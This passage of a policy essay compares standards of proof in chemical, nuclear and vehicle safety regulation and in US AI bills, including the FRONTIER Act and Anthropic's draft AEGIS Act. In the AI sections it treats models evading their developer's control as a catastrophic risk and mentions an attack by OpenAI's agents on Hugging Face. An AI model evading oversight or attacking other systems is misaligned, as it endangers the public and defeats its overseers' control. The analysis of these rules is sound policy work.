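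The EPA argued that the petition did not contain enough evidence to make it reconsider the tolerances. Two of the three Ninth Circuit judges disagreed in *League of United Latin American Citizens v. Regan* (2021). The statute lets the EPA "leave in effect" a tolerance only if it determines that the tolerance is safe, and the agency had denied the petition without making that determination. The court gave the EPA 60 days either to revoke the tolerances or to change them and publish a finding that the new ones were safe.

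Judge Jay Bybee dissented. He thought the majority had misallocated "the risk of nonpersuasion", or burden of proof, and had overruled the EPA on technical questions within its expertise. The majority's approach also carries a practical risk, because opponents might be able to force repeated safety reviews by raising doubts about old tolerances. But the statute's wording supports the majority, because it makes food containing pesticide residue illegal unless the EPA makes an exception, and it requires the exception to be safe for as long as it lasts.

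In August 2021 the EPA announced that it would revoke every chlorpyrifos tolerance, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Ninth Circuit Finds Chlorpyrifos Tolerances Unlawful* (2021). Sugar beet growers and other farm groups sued. The Eighth Circuit overturned the revocation in *RRVSG Assoc. v. Michael Regan* (2023) because the EPA, facing a tight deadline, had wrongly acted as if it had to revoke them all, when it could have cancelled some uses and kept others that met the safety standard. The ruling made chlorpyrifos legal on food crops again, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Eighth Circuit Ruling Revives Foods Uses for Chlorpyrifos*. In December 2024 the EPA proposed to revoke the tolerances for all but 11 crops.

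The two rulings are compatible. The EPA may not keep a tolerance that it cannot find safe, but before revoking all tolerances for chlorpyrifos, it must consider whether a smaller set would be safe. This duty is much lighter than the one in the asbestos case, where the EPA had to show that milder measures would fail. Any remaining use of chlorpyrifos must still meet the same standard of reasonable certainty.

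Chlorpyrifos was legal on food for all but about 20 months of the 16 years between the petition and the Eighth Circuit's decision. Doubt about the pesticide's safety was supposed to count against it, but in practice its use on food stayed legal for as long as the EPA put off a decision.

### "No data, no market"

The European Union makes manufacturers do more of the work of showing that their chemicals are safe. Its main chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and submit safety data. Higher tonnages require more demanding tests. From ten tonnes a year, the company must usually add a chemical safety report that assesses the hazards and explains how users can control the risks. The registration requirement covers old chemicals as well as new ones, with deadlines that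 ran until 2018.

To register a substance, the agency checks that the company's dossier is complete and issues a number. The company can then sell the substance even though no one has approved it or found it safe. The company has only a burden of evidence, since it must produce data but doesn't have to persuade anyone.

In 2018, roughly three-quarters of the dossiers the agency examined in detail lacked important safety information. The agency tends to pick dossiers that look weak, so the share among all dossiers was probably lower. The problem was still serious enough that in 2020 the EU raised the minimum proportion of dossiers the agency must examine from 5% to 20%. When the agency finds a gap, it orders the company to fill it. The missing study can take years, and despite the slogan "no data, no market", the company can usually go on selling the substance in the meantime.

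Authorisation is much stricter. It applies to a list of especially worrying substances, such as some that cause cancer. After a set date, nobody may use a listed substance without permission from the European Commission. The applicant must show either that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. In 2019 the EU's General Court annulled permission to use two lead pigments in paint because the Commission had granted it while still unsure whether there were alternatives. The court held that this doubt should have counted against the applicant. For most other chemicals, the authorities must show an unacceptable risk before they can restrict a use.

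The Commission planned to propose a broad revision of REACH in 2025 but had not done so by the end of the year.

### What the different burdens produced

REACH has generated dossiers on more than 20,000 substances, including many old ones that American law had left untested. Pesticide law produces more thorough evidence on far fewer products. The House committee estimated that the health and environmental data for one pesticide usually cost $8 million and took five years to produce. The 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act was much less expensive for manufacturers, but it also gave regulators far less information. Even a patchy European dossier gives the authorities something specific to challenge, while the EPA often had nothing specific to challenge when a notice came without test results.

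Demanding evidence also removes products that nobody has shown to be dangerous. After Congress ordered new tests of older pesticides in 1988, manufacturers dropped many of the products rather than pay for the studies. Some of those pesticides may have been harmful, but others may have protected a crop too small to justify the expense. Companies also withdraw notices for new chemicals when they expect the EPA to impose restrictions. A regulator that counted every withdrawal as a danger avoided would overestimate the benefits of its standard of proof.

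## How closely do courts check a regulator's safety finding?

The judges who overturned the EPA's asbestos ban agreed that asbestos was dangerous, and the judges who upheld the Oyster Creek renewal did not decide for themselves whether the steel was thick enough. In both cases the court was reviewing an agency's decision rather than making its own. Judges may have to uphold a decision they suspect is wrong, and they can strike down one they agree with because the agency explained it badly.

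### Two tests for judges and one for agencies

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 gives courts two main tests. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, which covers most rules, a court asks whether the agency considered the right factors and rationally connected the evidence to its decision. Under the substantial-evidence test, which applies mainly after formal hearings, the court asks whether the record contains enough evidence for a reasonable mind to accept the finding. Antonin Scalia, then an appeals judge, argued in 1984 that both tests require the same amount of factual support and differ mainly in where the court may look for it.

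Both tests are separate from the standard of proof that the agency itself applies. The Securities and Exchange Commission permanently barred a mutual fund manager from his profession after finding, on a preponderance of the evidence, that he had broken antifraud laws. He argued that such a severe penalty required clear and convincing evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court held 7–2 in *Steadman v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1981) that a preponderance is enough in formal hearings under the Act.

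The Act uses the words "substantial evidence" in its sections on both agency hearings and judicial review. Justice William Brennan read them as a preponderance standard in the section on hearings, because a 1946 House report had told agencies to weigh the evidence on each side. In the section on judicial review, they mean only that a reasonable person could accept the finding. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, noted that courts had traditionally demanded clear and convincing proof of fraud.

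Suppose a licensing board hears conflicting experts, decides that an AI model is 55% likely to meet the legal limit, and approves it. Judges who would have said 40% should still uphold the approval if the board's view was reasonable. If the board had said 45% and refused, they would probably have had to uphold that decision too. A court ruling that upholds a regulator's finding is therefore weak evidence that the finding was correct.

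### Acting before the proof is complete

In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon. The Clean Air Act let the agency control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health". Nobody disputed that lead was poisonous in high doses or that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also took in lead from food, and some children from flakes of old paint, so researchers could not isolate the effect of petrol. They also had no proper control group, because everyone breathed air containing lead.

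In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), manufacturers challenging an EPA rule argued that the agency had to prove actual harm, or at least that harm was probable. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down, but the full court reinstated it by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town even if it ends up missing it. He held that danger depends on both the probability and the severity of a harm, so a small chance of a grave harm may be enough. This resembles the expected-risk rule, although Wright did not calculate anything.

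The manufacturers also wanted proof that lead from petrol was dangerous "in and of itself". Wright answered with a hypothetical in which air gave someone 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood and food gave them another 30. Neither source alone would be harmful, but the total of 60 would be. On the manufacturers' theory, no agency could regulate either source.

Wright wrote that the court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" where a law is precautionary and the evidence is "on the frontiers of scientific knowledge". The EPA could rely on trends and preliminary data, but not on "hunches or wild guesses".

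A national health survey later found that the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, as refiners put less lead in petrol. This supported the EPA's view that petrol was an important source of that lead. The judges did not have that evidence in 1976, and they would presumably have upheld the same reasoning if the forecast had turned out wrong.

### How large a risk must an agency find?

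The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits workers' exposure to benzene, an industrial chemical that can cause leukaemia. In 1978 it lowered the limit from 10 parts per million of air to 1. Evidence of harm even at the old limit was "sketchy at best", according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980). OSHA relied instead on a general policy for carcinogens. Because nobody had shown that any dose was safe, it chose the lowest limit industry could feasibly meet.

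At oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), Justice John Paul Stevens remarked, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result," according to *Safety Law—Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case*. The industry won by five votes to four. Stevens wrote the main opinion, which is a plurality opinion because fewer than five justices joined it.

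Stevens reasoned that a workplace is not unsafe merely because it carries some risk. OSHA first had to show that the existing limit more likely than not left a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2% benzene.

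These odds differ by a factor of a million largely because one is for a single drink of water and the other is for repeated exposure. Someone who has four drinks of water a day for 70 years has about 102,000 drinks, for a total risk of about 1 in 10,000, which is a tenth of the risk in the benzene example. An AI law that limited "the risk" from a model would be similarly ambiguous unless it specified whether it meant the risk per request, per user or per year.

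Stevens allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported. The agency did not need scientific certainty or have to express the risk as an exact probability. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with three colleagues, accused the plurality of ignoring the statute's plain meaning. He thought the ruling placed the "burden of medical uncertainty" on workers.

In 1987 OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million again, this time with an estimate that the risk at 10 parts per million was well above one in a thousand. The litigation had produced a better justification for the same limit, but workers had spent years under the weaker limit of 10.

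### A prediction about buried waste

Before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a reactor, it must consider how the reactor and its waste will affect the environment. The Commission put standard figures for these effects in a table that applied to every plant. For the long-term storage of the most dangerous waste, the Commission assumed that nothing would escape once workers had sealed the underground repository. U.S. Supreme Court documents call this the "zero-release" assumption.

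The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected that nobody had built such a repository. The Commission admitted some uncertainty but thought a significant release very unlikely. A lawyer defending the assumption told the U.S. Supreme Court that groundwater might get in, but it moved so slowly that the waste would decay and become very diluted before reaching the surface. The lawyer said the most exposed person would receive a dose roughly equal to natural background radiation.

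In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Court accepted the assumption without dissent. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a court reviewing predictions "at the frontiers of science" must generally be "at its most deferential".

That line can suggest more than the case decided. The Commission used the assumption to compare environmental effects, not to find that a particular repository was safe. It had also deliberately overestimated other releases in the same table, which partly made up for the optimistic assumption of zero releases. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1983), it had disclosed the uncertainty, as the case law on environmental statements required. The United States still has no permanent repository for used fuel from power reactors, so the prediction has not been tested in practice.

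### Reasons for removing a safety rule

In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit new cars with airbags or automatic seatbelts. By 1981 manufacturers planned to use automatic belts in nearly all cars, mostly a type that owners could detach permanently. The department's road safety agency expected many owners to detach them. It cancelled the rule, saying it could no longer be confident that the rule would save lives.

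Insurers sued and won at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co* (1983). All nine justices agreed that the agency should have explained why it did not simply require airbags. Five also found that the agency was "too quick to dismiss" the benefits of detachable automatic belts. An automatic belt protects people who do nothing, whereas drivers have to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip.

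*The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (Pierce, 2026) quotes the Supreme Court as saying that an agency must "examine the relevant data" and give "a satisfactory explanation" that connects the facts to its choice. A decision fails if the agency ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. Lawyers call this "hard look" review. The Court accepted that agencies must act under uncertainty, but held that an agency cannot "merely recite" the words "substantial uncertainty" to justify its actions.

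Justice William Rehnquist and three colleagues thought the agency's view of detachable belts was reasonable. Rehnquist added that a newly elected administration may legitimately weigh costs and benefits differently. His point has force, because the agency was forecasting drivers' habits with little direct evidence. But the majority identified a specific fact that the agency had overlooked, and judges could see it without engineering expertise.

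### Who loses when the evidence is thin?

OSHA lost the benzene case because it had too little evidence of danger, but a licensing law puts the burden on the company to show safety. Since 2009, the maker of a new tobacco product has had to show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA refused applications for flavoured e-cigarette liquids because the companies had not shown that the benefit to adult smokers outweighed the risk of attracting teenagers.

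The Fifth Circuit ruled for the companies. Carlton Fields' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* explains that the court accused the FDA of changing its evidence requirements after the application deadline and of ignoring marketing plans that the agency had called "critical". The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling in April 2025 but left the lower court to consider whether ignoring the plans had made any difference. Upholding the FDA's policy did not require the Court to think it wise, and Reason's *The Supreme Court Blesses the FDA's Rejection of Flavored Nicotine Vapes* calls it "unfair and irrational".

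Even when courts defer to a regulator, it matters whether the law requires evidence of risk or evidence of safety. If tests of an AI model were inconclusive, a court would probably overturn a restriction under a law that required a finding of significant risk, but uphold a refusal to license the model under a law that required evidence of safety.

A regulator that cannot justify a restriction may still be able to require monitoring. OSHA found too little evidence of significant risk to justify exposure limits for cotton dust in cottonseed mills. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the medical experts unanimously recommended health checks for the workers, partly to gather evidence about the risk. OSHA required the checks without setting a limit, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that choice.

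### Who decides what "adequate protection" means?

For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was permissible. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which herring fishers challenged a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. The fishing statute did not address whether they had to pay, and the lower courts had deferred to the agency. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still treat an agency's view as informative.

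The D.C. Circuit gave "great deference" to the EPA's reading of "will endanger" in the leaded petrol case. A court today would have to interpret those words itself. The result might not change, since Wright also thought the EPA's reading was correct.

The effect on "adequate protection" may also be modest. Chief Justice John Roberts recognised that Congress sometimes uses flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" to give agencies discretion. The court then sets the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. "Adequate" looks like another such word. If so, judges would decide whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may consider cost, as the D.C. Circuit did in 1987, but the Commission would still decide how thick a containment wall should be.

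Roberts also wrote that review of an agency's factual findings and policy choices remains deferential. Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin (2024), in *After Chevron*, warn against overstating the ruling, because *Chevron* covered only ambiguous statutes. Bolinder (2026) wants courts to first settle the limits of an agency's authority, without deference, and then ask whether the agency acted arbitrarily. At that second stage, he argues, judges should not interfere just because a decision seems unwise.

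Legal questions are sometimes hard to tell from technical ones. If the Commission decided that one core-damage accident per 1,000 reactor-years was adequate, it could call the decision an expert judgement about risk. Opponents could reply that no sensible reading of "adequate" allows so many accidents. A vaguer statute leads to more of these disputes, and a court has to classify each one as legal or technical before it knows how much to defer.

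### Deference after *Loper Bright*

A year later the Supreme Court emphasised deference again. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah, after preparing a 3,600-page environmental statement. The D.C. Circuit faulted the statement for not fully considering extra drilling and refining elsewhere. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that courts owe "substantial deference" to an agency's choices about what such a statement covers, including its predictive and scientific judgements.

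Lawyers disagree about how new this is. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) suggests that the Court may have clarified the standard, modified it, or announced an entirely new one. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Environmental law in the 2024-25 Supreme Court term* describes a special "super deference", which the Court tied to the environmental statute being purely procedural. If that is right, the case offers limited help to an agency defending a licence, because a safety statute requires a finding that the public is protected, not just a thorough report.

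Lower courts have mostly followed the ruling, according to Mondaq, but one judge threw out a Forest Service plan because the agency had made findings about how well the plan would protect the environment before deciding where its temporary roads would go. As in the automatic seatbelt case, the court found a missing step in the agency's reasoning and did not need to settle a scientific dispute.

### How hard should judges look?

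Two judges in the *Ethyl* majority disagreed about how courts should review scientific evidence. Chief Judge David Bazelon thought it dangerous for "technically illiterate judges" to review it themselves, and wanted courts to focus on whether the agency's procedures were fair and open. Judge Harold Leventhal replied that Congress had given judges the task, so they had to learn enough science to do it.

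Supporters of deference can add that litigation is slow. The dispute over the nuclear waste table lasted more than ten years. Strict review also encourages agencies to write longer documents to protect themselves, which delays both useful products and useful restrictions. And there is little reason to expect three generalist judges to answer a close technical question more accurately than the agency did.

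The case for closer scrutiny is that agencies can make mistakes for reasons unrelated to science, such as wanting to please a president, protect an earlier decision or meet a deadline. *Summer 2026 Update* (Hickman, Pierce and Walker, 2026) notes that the Supreme Court has overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that let Congress protect members of some independent commissions from dismissal. Officials whom a president can dismiss at will may find it harder to refuse a licence that the president wants. That weakens the argument for trusting their expertise, though the president's power to dismiss them also makes them more accountable to voters.

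Leventhal's approach seems better for safety findings, as long as judges use what they learn to check the regulator's reasoning, not to substitute their own estimate of the risk. A court can check whether the regulator addressed contrary test results or disclosed what the tests left out.

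## What standards of proof do AI laws, bills and official proposals set?

As of autumn 2026, no American law requires developers to convince a regulator that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. State laws mostly require developers to disclose how they manage the risks, and the main federal proposals focus on when the government may stop a model. Under a European code, developers judge for themselves whether the risks are acceptable. The laws, proposals and code differ in who must show what, how convincing the evidence must be and how much risk is allowed.

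### Reasonable assurance and reasonable care

California's SB 1047 came closest to requiring proof of safety. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in 2024 to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. An earlier version required developers to provide reasonable assurance that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of such harm. In August 2024 the legislature changed this to requiring reasonable care to prevent such risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

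Reasonable assurance depends on what the evidence shows about the model, while reasonable care depends on how the developer behaved. A developer could run every test that a careful company would run and get results that still leave real doubt about whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. That developer may have tested with reasonable care, but it cannot offer reasonable assurance. If it released the model anyway, a court could decide that a careful company would not have, and the developer would then fail both standards.

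Reasonable care can require more than common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lost barges because their tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios. But courts normally weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is not allowed to do so when it decides what adequate protection requires.

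The two standards also tend to put the burden of proof on different parties. A developer has to provide reasonable assurance before release, but someone else usually has to prove a lack of reasonable care, often after harm has occurred. The AI LEAD Act, a liability bill introduced in the U.S. Senate, would require the claimant to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the developer failed to exercise reasonable care.

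The change therefore weakened SB 1047, but less than some of the bill's supporters feared. The final text still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, no matter how careful the developer had been.

### Disclosure laws and the European safety margin

Later state laws require less. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills won little support, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law.

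California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. They must also summarise their risk assessments before deploying powerful new models and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to Anthropic, an AI developer that endorsed the bill. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also rely on disclosure or audits. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have banned deploying any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban.

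Under a disclosure law, the developer chooses both its risk tolerance and its standard of proof. It could comply by publishing and following a framework that requires only weak evidence. The law still has some effect, because a developer that promises strong evidence can face penalties for not gathering it, and outsiders can compare its promises with those of its competitors.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public, acceptable. They write their own criteria for that judgement and must justify them to the EU's AI Office.

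The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for limitations in the tests and uncertainty about the safeguards. Suppose a developer decides that a model scoring 50 on a test of laboratory skills would be too dangerous without stronger safeguards. With a 10-point margin, it would also have to treat a score of 43 as too dangerous. Such a margin partly serves as a standard of proof, much like the extra factor of ten for children in pesticide law. But Congress specified that factor, whereas the Code lets the developer choose the size of the margin. More usefully, the Code requires signatories to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

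### The FRONTIER Act's benefit-risk test

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

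This test has no upper limit on risk. Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits a year, and an assessor values a life at $9 million, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. An attack that killed 1,000 people would count as $9 billion of harm, so the model would pass even if it contributed to five such attacks every year. The bill doesn't require anyone to put a dollar value on lives, but its definition doesn't rule it out. Nuclear law does set a limit, because it requires a minimum of adequate protection regardless of cost.

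The definition also compares a model's total benefits with its total risk, so a developer whose model already passed the test would not need to install a $1 million safeguard, even if it would halve the risk of a catastrophe. British safety law would almost certainly require the safeguard, because it requires precautions unless their cost is grossly disproportionate.

Weighing benefits may still be justified, because a model that helps attackers find software flaws may help defenders fix many more. A fixed limit on the harm the model could contribute to might keep it from those defenders. But the comparison is only as reliable as the evidence for both the harms and the benefits, and a developer's "anticipated" benefits may be based on little more than sales projections.

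### Who decides whether a model passes?

A developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation to apply the test if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The Commerce Department would license verifiers after finding that they were independent of the industry and used adequate methods. A verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards and practices achieved acceptable mitigation.

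A smaller company that still counted as a large developer would need only an annual audit of whether it had followed its own framework. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares this audit to checking that a student has answered the essay question, and the fuller assessment to judging the argument. He supports the bill but points out that a company could spend well over $10 billion before earning enough revenue to need the fuller assessment. The bill lets Commerce raise the computing threshold that defines a frontier model but not lower it, and King wants Commerce to be able to do both.

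The bill does not specify how sure a verifier must be. Because the definition involves probabilities, a verifier could treat it as an expected-risk rule and count its doubts about the tests as part of the risk. A verifier chosen by the developer would then have to decide how likely the tests are to be wrong.

The bill's penalties give verifiers mixed incentives. Commerce must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. That gives a verifier with doubts a reason to write a critical report. But the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

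A critical report would not automatically stop a release. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it had done or planned to do about the recommended corrections, and the verifier would then give its opinion of that response. The bill sets fines for failing to hire a verifier or give it access, but none for failing the benefit-risk test. Commerce's regulations could make some corrections compulsory. King sees flexibility as the bill's greatest virtue, because technical standards written into law would soon go out of date. But that flexibility would also let a developer legally release a model without convincing its verifier.

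### Who carries the burden when Commerce suspends a model?

The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The burden of proof changes along the way:

1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary needs only a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days.
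2. **Hearing.** The developer has ten days to request one. The Secretary must decide within 30 days and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. **Final order.** The Secretary must make a written finding that the risk exists and explain the factual basis. The order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.
4. **Request to lift the order.** The developer can apply at any time, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer. The bill does not assign the burden here, but a developer that offered no new evidence after one refusal could expect another.
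5. **Court.** A federal court in Washington, D.C., can set aside a final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The developer would have to show that it was.

The government therefore carries the burden until the final order. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes a hearing where the Secretary must justify the order. But the Secretary also decides whether the justification is good enough, or can appoint the official who conducts the hearing. Except for constitutional claims, no court may review a provisional order until a final order replaces it. A developer could lose 45 days of business without anyone independent weighing the evidence.

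### What counts as "adequate evidence"?

The bill does not define the phrase, but federal procurement rules do. An agency can suspend a contractor on adequate evidence of misconduct, meaning enough information to support a reasonable belief that it occurred. In *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), the D.C. Circuit compared this standard to the probable cause that police need for an arrest, which is more than suspicion and less than a trial requires. To exclude the contractor for longer, the agency generally needs a preponderance of the evidence.

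A developer could argue that the Secretary also needs a preponderance of the evidence, because the Supreme Court required one in *Steadman* for formal hearings under the Administrative Procedure Act. This argument looks weak, since Congress can choose another standard and "adequate evidence" appears to be one. The procurement comparison suggests a better objection, which is that the FRONTIER Act sets no higher standard of proof for a final order, even though the Secretary could renew that order indefinitely.

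The Secretary's claim is also fairly easy to prove. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so the risk must be imminent but the harm need not be. Suppose the evidence suggests a 2% chance that a model will help someone carry out a deadly attack within a year. If 2% is "material", which the bill doesn't say, the Secretary would need adequate evidence that the 2% chance exists, not that an attack is likely. The D.C. Circuit read the EPA's power over leaded petrol in a similar way, because something can endanger people even if the harm never happens.

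This combination would make a suspension easy to order and hard to overturn. That suits an emergency, since losing six weeks of sales is far less harmful than a disaster. But it would also give a lot of power to an official who might dislike a particular company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The FRONTIER Act would offer some protection by barring federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model over imminent catastrophic risk in any other way.

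### Anthropic's alternative: a judge decides

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It uses the same thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, but requires the danger to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending one, as CNA reported.

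Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the outside evaluators who had examined the model. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not mention the harm from leaving the model running.

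In reactions that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected on his blog, thezvi, Calvin called the requirements an "absurdly high bar" and said that Commerce would also have to explain why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. A similar duty to rule out milder measures helped defeat the EPA's asbestos ban, after the agency had spent ten years preparing its case.

Suppose Commerce's experts think a model can evade its developer's control, the developer's experts disagree, and both views are reasonable. Under the FRONTIER Act, a suspension would begin at once and a court should uphold it. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would normally keep running until the judge ruled. Unless the bill set a different standard, the judge would probably apply the preponderance of the evidence standard, so Commerce would lose if the evidence was evenly balanced.

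Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He said someone who took safety seriously might still want a weaker shutdown power if they did not trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, similarly wanted courts to apply "a meaningful standard" to guard against abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody used the power. He compared the proposal to emergency powers over workplace and chemical dangers.

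Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake about frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should stop the model first and argue afterwards. He said workplace law already lets the government obtain a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He also considered the damage thresholds too high, noting that the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, fell far below them. That comparison is not quite right for suspensions, since both bills count the risk of future harm, and an attack that did little damage could still be strong evidence that a model might do much more.

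The FRONTIER Act's approach seems better for the first few weeks, when wrongly stopping a model costs money but wrongly leaving it running could kill people. Each 90-day renewal strengthens the case for having an independent judge weigh the evidence afresh, but the Act never gives the developer that review.

The two bills also differ on who could improve the standard later. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could write detailed rules for frameworks and verifiers. Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and would never allow Commerce to set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. A judge assessing a suspension under that draft would therefore lack the kind of technical rules that give "reasonable assurance" most of its meaning in nuclear law.

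Both bills would override parts of state law, including disclosure and audit requirements like those in SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from requiring outside approval for a model's release on the ground of catastrophic risk, so they couldn't set a stricter standard of proof for such approvals. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic said within days of the leak that it would rewrite its draft's wording on state laws. Cimino promised only further discussion of the burden of proof.

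King wrote that the House had referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees. Congress then left Washington until after the November elections. On 5 November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described Anthropic's text as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | What must be shown | By whom | How convincingly | Level of risk |
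|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed 2024) | Failure to take reasonable care, or release of a model that is too risky | The state, in court | Probably a preponderance of the evidence | "Unreasonable" risk of critical harm |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Required disclosures or audits | The developer | No standard for safety itself | Largely the developer's choice |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risks are acceptable | The developer | With a safety margin of unspecified size | Criteria that the developer writes and justifies |
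| FRONTIER Act, assessment | Mitigation is acceptable | No burden assigned; a licensed verifier judges | The verifier's professional judgement | Anticipated benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, suspension | An imminent catastrophic risk exists | The Commerce Secretary | "Adequate evidence" at the hearing; no stated standard for a final order | "Foreseeable and material" risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
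| Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act, suspension | An imminent risk from one of three sources exists | The Commerce Department | A judge must be persuaded, "without deference" | Foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the same thresholds |

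## Should frontier AI be held to a numerical confidence level or a formal guarantee?

The laws and bills on frontier AI do not specify how confident anyone must be that a model is safe. Researchers have proposed several standards, which range in strictness from expert judgment of a written argument to mathematical proof.

### Expert judgement

Under Buhl and colleagues' approach, a developer writes a safety case and experts decide whether it is convincing. The experts can consider almost any evidence, including evidence nobody knows how to measure. But "convincing" is vague, as the disagreement between Google DeepMind and its outside reviewers showed.

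*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the engineering practice behind it. In established industries, engineers start a safety case while designing a system and keep revising it until the system leaves service. An AI safety case usually starts from a finished model and argues that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers test propellers against bird strikes, but they don't call an aircraft safe merely because it passed its tests.

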